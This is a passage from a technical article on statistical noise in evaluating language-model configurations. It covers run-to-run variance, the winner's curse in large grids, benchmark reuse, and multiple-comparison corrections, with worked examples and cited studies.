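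A simple statistical model explains the rule. Suppose two models have the same probability of success u on each item, and u follows a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which places most items near 0 or 1. Item difficulty then cancels in the difference between their scores, leaving only run-to-run noise. The variance of this noise per item is E[2u(1 − u)] = p(1 − p), the same as the total variance of one answer.

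By this rule, a difference in the running example would have a standard error of 2.1 points rather than 1.65, so the example is less noisy than most real benchmarks. With a standard error of 2.1 points, a gap must reach 4.2 points to be statistically significant. A single run of each configuration would put the two in the wrong order 32% of the time if the true gap were 1 point, 18% if it were 2 points, and 1% if it were 5 points.

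Wang also finds that run-to-run noise in a paired comparison usually exceeds item-sampling noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per item, the standard error from item sampling was typically less than half the standard error from reruns. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the item-sampling error was about a sixth of the rerun error.

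On HumanEval, a small programming benchmark with 164 items, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to distinguish them, or about 8 points for a paired test. If the researchers also average away most of the run-to-run noise, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.

The pattern has exceptions. Item-sampling noise was larger on CRUXEval at temperature 0.2, as described earlier. On multiple-choice tests where models score close to random guessing, the total noise was closer to that of independent guesses than to the rule-of-thumb value. Two coding systems on SWE-bench Verified also fell outside the trend because they differed by a fixed filter rather than by freshly generated answers. All the measurements come from benchmarks that grade correctness.

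Comparing two configurations task by task doesn't correct for run-to-run noise. In a small example from Jarmak, one configuration led the baseline by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a single run on five coding tasks. Its advantage on one task was 0.300, which averages to 0.06 over five tasks and so accounts for the entire lead. When she ran both configurations three times, they scored the same on that task every time, and the overall lead shrank to 0.0035. The original lead came from one bad attempt by the baseline.

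### Why a test on two models doesn't compare two training methods

Suppose A and B are the same base model trained with two different methods. McNemar's test is a test of whether these two trained models differ, not whether the methods do, because retraining the base model with the same method would produce a slightly different model.

Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych demonstrated the problem in 2018 with earlier language-processing systems. They took one score from each of two systems built by an identical method and tested the difference. Jarmak recounts that up to 26% of such comparisons were significant at the 5% level. The models may really have differed, but the method could not have caused the difference because it was the same for both.

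The running example shows how this happens. Suppose that retraining shifts a configuration's true score by a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two equally good methods then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{1.65^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.2 \text{ points},$$

but the test still uses 1.65. It declares a difference in 14% of comparisons instead of 5%. A standard deviation of about 1.7 points would be enough to reach 26%.

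Adding test items makes a significance test more likely to find a difference between two models whose training methods are equally good. With 5,000 items, the test can detect much smaller differences between the models, and half of all such comparisons would come out significant. Someone who plans to deploy one of the two models can rely on the result, but a researcher who wants to recommend a training method needs several trained models for each method.

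### From pairs to a whole ranking

The 48 configurations in the running example form 1,128 pairs. If all the true scores were equal, the ranking would be pure noise. If they instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single run would put about 7% of the pairs, or 82, in the wrong order, but the rank correlation between the true and observed orders would still be about 0.97.

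The ordering errors are concentrated among configurations with similar true scores. The true scores would span about 22 points, so neighbouring configurations would be about half a point apart on average. With a single run each, two configurations that far apart come out in the wrong order 38% of the time. The ranking reliably separates strong configurations from weak ones, but it is little help in determining whether a configuration is really 11th or 14th.

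If the true scores had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the ranking would put 17% of the pairs in the wrong order. The reliability of a ranking therefore depends as much on the spread of the true scores as on the noise.

Real evaluations show the same pattern. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues tested their eight models on the 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step. When they compared the rankings from single runs with the ranking from all three runs together, at least one pair of models was in a different order in 10 of 12 cases. They describe these cases as combinations of language and prompt, but there are only four such combinations, so they presumably counted each of the three runs separately.

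The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a single swap among the 28 pairs is enough to count. If each of the seven pairs of neighbours had an independent 22% chance of swapping, 82% of rankings would contain a swap. But the reference ranking was built from the same three runs, so each run helped determine the order it was compared with. Fresh runs would probably have shown more inversions. The team found that using two runs removed about 83% of the inversions, but that figure is also too favourable, because the two runs make up two-thirds of the reference.

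Their data also support using single runs in one respect. When they tested whether other models differed significantly from the leader, Grok-4, one run gave the same verdicts as three. Most models were far behind. Only o3-mini was close, at 77.5% against 79.7%, and the two were statistically indistinguishable even with all the data combined.

A three-run reference is also noisy. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran every configuration 30 times on each of six tasks. It tested ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and tested 12 models with a plain prompt, but didn't cross all models with all methods. The strategies included step-by-step reasoning and various ways of searching through partial solutions.

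On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, the better of the top two strategies won 77% of single-run comparisons. The better of the top two models, o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, won 88%. In the running example, a gap of about 1.0 points on a fixed benchmark would give the 77% odds, and a gap of about 1.7 points would give the 88% odds. Every run used the same items, so these percentages reflect only run-to-run noise. The odds of getting the same order on new questions would be lower.

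Over all six tasks, some differences were far too large for noise to reverse. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.76 and the next model, DeepSeek V3.2, averaged 0.65, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.01. But when the researchers varied the reasoning effort of three models and ran each setting ten times, the differences in quality were not statistically reliable. A grid that includes several effort levels of the same model is therefore likely to contain pairs that can't be ranked reliably from one run. The ICLR 2026 version of *ReasonBENCH*, with ten models, also found that noise was often large enough to change rankings.

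*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of someone reading a single-run grid. Each of its 13 configurations ran once on each of 100 public tasks. In each task, the configuration received descriptions of real laboratory experiments and ranked the experiments by outcome, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. The score for a task is the rank correlation with the measured order, so random answers average 0 and a perfect answer scores 1.

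The average scores fell into two groups, with six configurations between 0.393 and 0.478 and seven between 0.227 and 0.315. After a correction for the number of tests, 17 of the 78 pairs differed significantly, none of them within the same group.

To measure run-to-run noise, the team ran one configuration, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, five more times on 29 of the tasks. The reliability of a single run was 0.655, with a 95% interval from 0.389 to 0.846. This coefficient describes how well one run separates the tasks this configuration does well on from those it does badly on. It doesn't measure the reliability of the ranking of the 13 configurations, which averages over many tasks.

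For the ranking itself, Tu and colleagues simulated 10,000 reruns by adding noise of the measured size to every score:

| What stayed the same | Share of simulated reruns |
|---|---|
| All six leading configurations above the other seven | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in first place | 82% |
| The exact order of all 13 | 0.1% |

These figures apply to the benchmark's fixed set of 100 tasks. When the simulation also drew a new sample of tasks each time, the two groups stayed apart in only 69.2% of cases, so even the broad division between them is much less certain for new tasks.

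The percentages are rough because the simulation applied one configuration's noise to all 13, and four of the 29 tasks accounted for 71% of that noise. First place is also less certain than 82%, because safety refusals left Opus 5.5 with scores on only 44 of the 100 tasks.

The drop from 98.6% to 69.2% fits another of their results. Among nine configurations with scores on the same 86 tasks, 20% of the variance in scores came from run-to-run noise. Another 49% came from lasting differences in which tasks suited which configuration, and these don't cancel when two configurations are compared on the same tasks. Item sampling therefore caused most of the noise in paired comparisons here, whereas Wang usually found the reverse. A team can't assume without checking that reruns will remove most of the noise in its own comparisons.

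### When one run is enough

A single run of each configuration is often enough to rank two configurations if the gap between them is large. In the running example, single runs put two configurations with a true gap of 5 points in the wrong order about once in 800 comparisons. In the ophthalmology grid, GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano differed by at least 12 points at every effort level on the full set, so rerunning those cells just to find out which model is better would have been a poor use of money.

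Using more test items has a similar effect. With 5,000 items instead of 500, the standard error of a difference in the example falls from 1.65 to 0.52 points. A gap of about 1 point is then enough for significance in a single test, and one run puts two configurations with a true 1-point gap in the wrong order 3% of the time instead of 27%.

Kübler and colleagues tested whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make it worse. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that stored some of its internal calculations at lower precision. The lower-precision version scored 0.79 points lower over several benchmarks. An unpaired analysis couldn't separate this drop from noise, but their one-sided version of McNemar's test, which is paired, gave a p-value of about 0.00002. In other comparisons they could confirm drops as small as 0.3 points. Confirming a drop that small takes about 30,000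 items if the two versions disagree on 10% of them, which they consider typical.

Two versions of one model give the same result on most items. Different models disagree more often, so comparing them with the same precision takes more items. Adding items doesn't reduce the error from shocks that move a whole run's score. If those shocks have a standard deviation of 1 point, as assumed earlier, the standard error of the difference between two runs can't fall below 1.4 points.

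One run can also be enough when choosing the wrong configuration would do little harm. A developer may well choose the worse of two close configurations, but loses little by it. The loss would be larger if the configurations were far apart, but then a mistake is unlikely. In the running example, someone who always picks the higher scorer of two loses less than 0.3 points on average, whatever the true gap is. For many everyday decisions, avoiding that loss isn't worth a second run.

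All these probabilities apply to two configurations chosen before anyone has seen the scores, and not to the winner of a grid of 48.

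## Why the best score in a large grid is too high

Suppose two configurations both have a true score of 64%, and chance independently makes each observed score either 2 points too high or 2 points too low, with equal probability. Each observed score averages 64%, but the higher of the two averages 65%. The higher score is 62% only when both scores are too low, which happens one time in four, and it is 66% otherwise.

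Reporting the highest score after seeing all of them creates an upward bias, because the highest score probably includes some luck. A researcher who decided in advance to report the first configuration would avoid this bias. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, trace the idea of the winner's curse to auction theory and find the same effect on public leaderboards, where it is worst when many models are nearly tied.

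### How the largest error grows with the size of the grid

The more configurations a grid has, the luckier the luckiest one will be. If M errors are independent and follow the same bell curve (a normal distribution), the largest of them averages $d_M$ standard errors, where

$$d_M = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, M \, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{M-1}\, dx.$$

Here φ(x) is the probability density of one error at x, and Φ(x) to the power M − 1 is the probability that all the others lie below x. The factor M is there because any of the errors could be the largest. *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (2019) points out that there is no known general formula for the result. A computer can easily calculate it, and a common approximation is √(2 log M), with the natural logarithm.

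The last two columns of the table apply this to the running example, in which all configurations are equally good. They show how far the top score exceeds its true value on average, first if the errors are independent and then if all configurations answer the same 500 items.

| Configurations | Largest error, in standard errors | √(2 log M) | Independent errors | Same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
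| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 48 | 2.23 | 2.78 | 4.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 7.0 points | 3.8 points |

The approximation is about half a standard error too high throughout. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives a correction term that lowers it to 2.29 standard errors for 48 configurations. The largest error grows slowly with the number of configurations. A few dozen already produce most of it, and going from 48 to 1,000 adds only about one standard error.

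### Why sharing items lowers the inflation

In the running example, each configuration's score is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{score}_j = 64\% + C + E_j$$

C is the error that all 48 configurations share because the items happened to be easy or hard. Its standard error is √(0.162/500), or 1.8 points. $E_j$ is configuration j's own error, which comes from run-to-run noise and from how well the items happened to suit it. Its standard error is √(0.068/500), or 1.17 points.

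C is the same for every configuration, so only the $E_j$ determine which one ranks first, and C averages zero over many studies. The top score therefore averages 66.6%, which is 2.23 × 1.17 = 2.6 points above the true score. By symmetry, the bottom score averages 61.4%. The best and worst configurations appear 5.2 points apart on average, although all the configurations are equally good. For two configurations chosen in advance, a gap of 3.2 points would be significant.

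The top score isn't always too high. In roughly one study in twelve, the items would be hard enough to push even that score below 64%.

The winner's score is 2.6 points too high as an estimate of its score on new items. About 1.9 of those points come from run-to-run noise and 0.7 from items that suited the winner. The 0.7 points are a real advantage on the fixed benchmark, so the winner's score there is too high by only about 1.9.

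Most real benchmarks are noisier than this example. The rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the difference between two scores, rather than 1.65. With that much noise, the top score among 48 equally good configurations would be about 3.4 points too high.

### Inflation and regret

When configurations really differ, the winner is ahead partly because it is better, so less of its lead is due to luck. In the extreme case, where one configuration is 20 points better than the rest and wins every time, its score has no upward bias because luck did not affect which configuration won.

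Between the extremes, suppose the 48 true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and each configuration's own error has a standard error σ of 1.17 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), apart from the shared error, and the winner leads the average by 2.23 times that. Luck accounts for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the lead, so

$$\text{inflation} = 2.23\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}, \qquad \text{regret} = 2.23\left(\tau - \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\right).$$

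*Inflation* is how far the winner's reported score exceeds its true score. *Regret* is how far the winner's true score falls below the highest true score in the grid.

| Standard deviation of the true scores | Inflation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equal) | 2.6 points | 0 |
| 1 point | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 2 points | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 points | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

Inflation and regret can be very different. If all configurations are equally good, inflation is at its highest, but regret is zero because there is no wrong choice. Regret never exceeds about 0.8 points in this example, whatever the spread, for the same reason that picking the higher scorer of two configurations leads to little regret.

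A developer who only wants a good configuration can usually pick the top cell safely. The inflated score becomes a problem when someone uses it as a measurement, for example to compare it with a rival's published result or to check whether a system meets a required accuracy.

### How large the inflation can get

These calculations assume normally distributed errors and a known correlation. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives an upper limit on the inflation without assuming a particular distribution. The expected largest error is at most c√V, where V is the sum of the error variances of all M configurations and c depends on how the errors are related. In the running example, √V is 14.9 points.

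| Errors of the configurations | Constant c | Bound for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Related in any way | $\sqrt{(M-1)/M}$ | 14.7 points |
| No pair negatively correlated | $(M-1)/M$ | 14.5 points |
| Independent | $\sqrt{(M-1)/(2M)}$ | 10.4 points |
| Independent, with identical distributions | $(M-1)/\sqrt{M(2M-1)}$ | 10.3 points |

The constants for the second and third rows are new, and the team checked all the proofs by computer. The bounds are *sharp*, meaning that some distribution of errors reaches each bound, so no smaller constant would work.

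For a grid of 48, these bounds are still far above the 4.8 and 2.6 points calculated earlier, because they allow for very uneven luck, such as one randomly chosen configuration getting a huge boost while the others all lose a little. Averages over hundreds of items don't behave like that. Sharing items usually lowers inflation, but the second row has a higher bound than the third because it has to cover every kind of noise without negative correlations, including some very odd kinds.

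The bounds are more useful for small comparisons. With five configurations, the bound in the last row is only about 15% above the value for normal errors. For large grids, it is better to assume normal errors and use another bound from *On the cover time of the emerging giant*. The largest error then averages at most √(2 log M) standard errors, no matter how the errors are correlated. In the running example, that is 6.0 points.

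### Shared and separate items in 448 selection problems

Viakhirev and colleagues also measured how much inflation occurs in practice. They ran one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four benchmarks in eight configurations, covering every combination of two temperatures, prompts with or without five worked examples, and step-by-step reasoning on or off. They also built five pools of small image and data classifiers.

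The simulation treated each configuration's score on all the recorded items as its true score. It then drew a small random sample of items, picked the configuration with the highest score on the sample, and compared that score with the configuration's true score. It repeated this 20,000 times for each of 448 combinations of pool, number of candidates, number of items and way of allocating the items.

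The table shows results for eight configurations and 64 items. In the shared design, every configuration answers all 64 items. In the separate design, each answers eight items of its own. *Optimism* is the winner's reported score minus the true score of the best configuration, so the winner's own score is inflated by optimism plus regret. All figures are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Shared items: optimism | Shared items: regret | Separate items: optimism | Separate items: regret |
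|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.09 | 0.44 | 18.87 | 2.54 |
| GSM8K | 1.09 | 0.48 | 6.87 | 0.45 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.75 | 0.42 | 8.18 | 0.30 |
| MATH-500 | 1.19 | 0.92 | 13.71 | 1.39 |

On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the winner's score was about 3.5 points too high with shared items and 21.4 points too high with separate ones. Across all settings, this optimism was typically about five times as large with separate items. Regret was much smaller than optimism in nearly every case.

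This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of sharing items, because it holds the number of items constant and not the number of answers. Eight configurations that share 64 items produce 512 answers, while eight configurations with eight separate items each produce only 64. On MMLU-Pro, the largest of the eight errors averaged 24.1 points with separate items and 5.2 with shared ones. If each configuration had answered 64 items of its own, that average would have been roughly 8.5 points instead of 24.1, since noise shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Most of the improvement therefore comes from answering more items, and the rest comes from sharing them. A team that has only 64 items is still better off running every configuration on all of them.

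The study also supports assuming normal errors for grids like the running example. The normal calculation often overestimated the optimism with very few items, but with a budget of 1,024 items the actual optimism was typically 96% of the prediction.

The inflation in a real single-run grid is probably higher than these results suggest. The team resampled only the items and kept each configuration's recorded answers fixed, so their figures leave out run-to-run noise, which causes almost three-quarters of the inflation in the running example.

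### A search in which only the seed changed

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained the same image classifier 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, and changed only the random seed. This is close to a grid of equal configurations. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely regard such a difference as significant and sometimes as grounds for publication.

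Picard also ran smaller experiments, one with longer training on CIFAR-10 and others that fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The last column below is a prediction calculated from the mean, the standard deviation and the expected maximum of as many normal errors as there were runs.

| Experiment | Seeds | Mean and standard deviation | Highest accuracy | Predicted highest |
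|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 ± 0.23 | 90.83 | 90.91 |
| CIFAR-10, long training | 500 | 90.70 ± 0.20 | 91.41 | 91.31 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48 ± 0.10 | 75.69 | 75.70 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 50 | 76.83 ± 0.11 | 77.09 | 77.08 |

The predictions are within 0.1 points of the results, so the top scores are about what luck alone would produce. The best network classified 90.83% of those test images correctly, but that score overstates the accuracy to expect from the training method, which gives 90.02% on average.

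Few researchers deliberately try thousands of seeds, but Picard worries that they do it by accident, because every small change to a model during development also changes the outcome of the random choices. Someone who tries 50 harmless changes and keeps the best version has in effect tried 50 seeds. The CIFAR-10 networks were well below the state of the art even then, and Picard acknowledges that better ones may vary less. A smaller spread would reduce the effect but not remove it, and published improvements at the top of a benchmark are often small too.

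### When one method gets more attempts than another

Inflation does the most harm to a comparison when it affects one side more than the other. Suppose a team tries its new method with 40 prompts on the 500 items of the running example, tries the older method with five, and reports the best score of each, and that all 45 variants are equally good. The best of 40 averages 2.16 standard errors above the truth and the best of five averages 1.16. Each configuration's own standard error is 1.17 points, so the new method appears about 1.2 points better on average. It also comes out ahead in 89% of such studies, because each of the 45 variants is equally likely to score highest and 40 of them use the new method.

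A published table usually shows one score per method, so the reader can't see the 40 attempts. The same problem can be hidden in a grid even when every cell gets equal treatment. If the researchers tried ten prompts in each of the 48 cells and kept the best, they searched 480 configurations, and the top score would be about 3.5 points too high instead of 2.6.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed an early remedy, which is to report how good a method's best score is expected to be after one attempt, two attempts and so on. Researchers can then compare two methods at the same number of attempts. The calculation needs no extra runs. If a team has tried a method with several randomly chosen settings, the expected best of n attempts is estimated as

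$$\hat{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\left[\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right],$$

where v runs over the observed scores and $\hat{P}$ is the share of attempts that scored at most v, or less than v. The bracket is the probability that the best of n random draws is exactly v. For example, suppose three attempts scored 60, 62 and 67. The expected best is 63.0 after one attempt, 64.6 after two and 65.4 after three.

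The last figure is lower than 67 because the formula assumes sampling with replacement, so the same attempt can be picked more than once. This makes the estimates too low, especially near the end of the curve. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) re-examined the estimator, and *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) added the first valid confidence bands for such curves.

The curves showed that the best model can depend on the budget. A simple logistic regression was expected to beat a neural network at classifying the sentiment of sentences if each got fewer than ten attempts, but the network was better with more. When Dodge's team compared three ways of representing words, the simplest was best with less than two hours of computing, a second was best between about six hours and a day, and a third was best with ten days. Of 50 papers they sampled from a 2018 conference, only 10%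 reported how many settings the researchers had tried.

If the budgets were unequal and the curves aren't available, a reader can still draw a conclusion when the method with fewer attempts wins, because giving it more would not have changed the result. A win by the method with more attempts could be due to either the method or the extra attempts.

The curve makes the search effort comparable, but it doesn't remove the inflation. Trying more settings raises the best score partly by finding better settings and partly by luck, and the curve doesn't separate the two. Dodge and colleagues calculated the curve from validation data, a separate set of items used for development, so that the test items could still give a fresh score for the chosen setting. In a single-run grid, the same items are usually used both to choose the setting and to score it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers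 the case where people search for a better prompt or pipeline on the benchmark itself.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested how much harm tuning on the test set does when every model is tuned the same way. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each of 40 combinations of architecture and task, they repeatedly tried 30 random settings and chose the best either on validation data or directly on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the scores, but often by less than other sources of noise, and it hardly changed the ranking when done for all models. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data was unfair. Every model got 30 attempts, so the result doesn't show that it is fair to compare a model given 40 attempts with one given five.

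### Why reused test sets kept their rankings

Picking winners by their test scores should also mislead machine learning as a field, because researchers have tested thousands of models on the same few public datasets and built new ones on whatever scored well. Building on earlier winners adds a further danger, since later models can adapt to chance features of a particular test set. In theory, the error from trying k models fixed in advance on n items grows like √(log k / n), but with deliberate adaptation it can grow like √(k/n), which is far worse.

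For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. This is reassuring, because if the later models had mainly adapted to the old test sets, their gains should have shrunk on the new images.

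The researchers think the scores fell mainly because the new images were slightly harder. When they chose images that more human labellers had recognised, average ImageNet accuracy rose by 14 points and exceeded accuracy on the original set. They could not rule out that reusing the original test set had inflated all scores by about the same amount, which would leave the models' ranking unchanged.

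*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder images by using 120 competitions on the platform Kaggle. Participants see their score on one part of the test set throughout a competition, and their score on a hidden part decides the winner. The two scores mostly agreed, even with up to 35,000 submissions. The top submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one point. Most large discrepancies came from competitions with very small test sets or a flawed split. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, 20 times as many as in the running example.

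Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found another reason why reusing test sets did so little harm in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Across 66 ImageNet models, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Chance affects similar models' scores in mostly the same way, so one model is less likely to get ahead of the others by luck.

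These findings are compatible with the inflation in the running example. Two ImageNet models disagree on about 15% of images, close to the 13.6% of items on which two configurations in the example disagree. But the ImageNet set has 50,000 images instead of 500 items, so the noise is about a tenth as large. The best of 48 equally good models would score only about 0.3 points too high, and the best of 1,000 about 0.4. The models Recht's team tested had accuracies from 21% to 83%, and errors that small can't change the order of models so far apart.

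Testing on new images can change the ranking near the top. The model that came first on the original ImageNet set, with 82.9%, fell to third on the new images, and the fourth-place model, with 82.5%, rose to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images after rounding. Roelofs and colleagues left changes in rank out of their analysis because when many entries are nearly tied, noise alone can move them many places. Reused benchmarks have been good at separating better models from worse ones, but they give little reason to trust the exact winner or its exact score.

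Moritz Hardt draws a similar distinction in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has the same title as Hardt's 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Hardt argues that rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, while absolute scores do not, but limits this claim to older benchmarks with a single task. Benchmarks for language models often average many tasks, and adding weak models to some of these benchmarks can change the order of the leading models.

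*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) also casts doubt on the usual explanation for why reuse was harmless, which is that developers mostly react only to clear new records and so learn little about the test set. The paper shows that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, because a model can then set a record in many ways. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions, each of which randomly sent questions to one of two models, and combined the submissions that the feedback favoured. When the feedback covered the separate tasks, the combined system came first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When the feedback covered only the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attack was deliberate, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary development runs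 into the problem.

Such adaptation cannot happen within a single grid if the researchers choose all the configurations before they see any scores. It becomes possible when they use the results to design a second grid and test it on the same items.

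## False differences when many configurations are compared

The 48 configurations form 1,128 pairs (48 × 47 / 2). If no two of them truly differ, testing every pair at the 5% level yields about 56 false differences on average.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, criticised studies that compare seven algorithms with 21 separate tests and then list the significant results. He reviewed five years of papers from a leading machine learning conference and found only a few each year that used the standard correction for the number of tests.

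The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is the *family-wise error rate*. For m independent tests at the 5% level, comparing configurations that perform equally well, it is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 34% for 8 tests and 64% for 20.

### Why false differences come in clusters

The 1,128 tests aren't independent, because a lucky run for one configuration affects all 47 pairs that include it. This doesn't change the average of 56 false positives, but it makes the number vary much more between studies. In the running example, the standard deviation is about 27, compared with 7 for independent tests.

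If the tests were independent, finding 100 significant pairs would be about six standard deviations above the average number of false positives, which would be near-certain evidence of real differences. The tests here are not independent, and 100 is only 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so a large number of significant pairs is weak evidence by itself. A study with no false positives is also more likely than it would be with independent tests, but it still happens less than once in a thousand studies.

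### Four corrections on five p-values

Suppose a team compares five new configurations with a baseline on the same 500 items. The p-values below use the paired standard error of 1.65 points. The last three columns show each correction's threshold and whether the difference passes it.

| Configuration | Lead over baseline | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
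| A | 4.8 points | 0.0036 | 0.01, yes | 0.01, yes | 0.01, yes |
| B | 4.2 points | 0.011 | 0.01, no | 0.0125, yes | 0.02, yes |
| C | 3.6 points | 0.029 | 0.01, no | 0.0167, no | 0.03, yes |
| D | 3.4 points | 0.039 | 0.01, no | not reached | 0.04, yes |
| E | 1.8 points | 0.275 | 0.01, no | not reached | 0.05, no |

Without a correction, A to D would all count as significant. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and only A remains significant. It keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

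*Holm's procedure* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni but can find more differences. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose three of the five configurations are truly equal to the baseline, so that declaring any of them different is a mistake. Before the first mistake, at most two differences can have been declared, so the mistake must happen at a threshold of 0.05/3 or lower. The chance that any of the three equal configurations has a p-value that low is at most 5%.

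The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared real. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the second smallest with 0.02 and so on, and finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold. It then declares that difference real, along with all those with smaller p-values. C would have been declared real even with a p-value of 0.035, because D meets its threshold. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A version that is valid under any dependence divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is 2.3 for five tests and 7.6 for 1,128.

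The choice between controlling the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate should depend mainly on how the results will be used. If a team wants a list of promising configurations to test again, a few false entries do little harm, but if it wants to announce one specific difference, it should control the family-wise error rate. Demšar considers false discovery rates less suitable for machine learning because the researcher must choose an acceptable rate, but this is a weak objection, since the other procedures also require someone to choose the 5% level.

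Benjamini-Hochberg also adapts to how much the configurations differ. If the 48 true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, testing all pairs would give about 365 significant differences without correction, 217 with Benjamini-Hochberg, and 45 with Bonferroni.

The fourth correction is a *bootstrap* of the largest difference, which estimates how big that difference would be by chance:

1. Subtract each configuration's average lead from its item-by-item differences with the baseline, so that no true difference remains.
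2. Draw 500 items at random with replacement, keeping all six configurations' answers to an item together.
3. Record the largest of the five leads or deficits, and repeat thousands of times.
4. Use the value that only 5% of these largest differences exceed as the threshold.

For the five comparisons in the table, the threshold would be about 4.1 points, compared with 4.25 for Bonferroni, so B would pass in addition to A. The threshold is lower because all five comparisons share the same baseline. The reduction is larger when some configurations give nearly identical answers, because they then count almost as one configuration in the bootstrap.

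Using the same items for every configuration lowers the threshold much more by reducing the standard error of paired differences than through the choice of correction. If each configuration had answered a separate set of 500 items, the Bonferroni threshold for all 1,128 pairs would be 12.4 points instead of 6.7.

### Naming the comparisons in advance

A team has fewer tests to correct for if it decides before the study which comparisons matter. The table shows the gap needed for significance in the running example and the chance that the Bonferroni test detects a true gap of 5 points.

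| Comparisons | Number | Bonferroni | Largest difference | Power at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned pair | 1 | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | 86% |
| New method against old, within each model | 8 | 4.5 points | 4.5 points | 62% |
| Every configuration against a baseline | 47 | 5.4 points | 5.1 points | 40% |
| All pairs | 1,128 | 6.7 points | 6.6 points | 15% |

The same data can therefore give a team an 86% or a 15% chance of confirming a real difference, depending on how many comparisons it tests. But the team must choose those comparisons before seeing the scores. If it picks the top configuration afterwards and tests it against the baseline as if that were the only planned comparison, it will declare a false difference in about 31% of studies where all configurations are equal.

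Comparisons planned in advance still need correction for multiple testing, because eight comparisons give eight chances of a false positive. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, notes that many textbooks exempt planned tests from correction and finds no scientific basis for this.

Researchers must also decide which tests belong in one family. Critics of correction argue that the choice is arbitrary, since a family could include every test in a scientist's career. Frane replies that the choice is somewhat subjective but can still be principled, like the choice of sample size. For a grid, a sensible family is every comparison the team would have announced if it had been significant.

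### Rank tests across several datasets

When a study covers several datasets, the *Friedman test* checks whether any configurations differ. It ranks the configurations on each dataset and asks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If so, the *Nemenyi test* looks for the pairs that differ. With k configurations and N datasets, two average ranks must differ by at least

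$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where q grows with k to allow for all the comparisons. Demšar recommended this approach because scores on different datasets are often not comparable, and ranks avoid averaging them.

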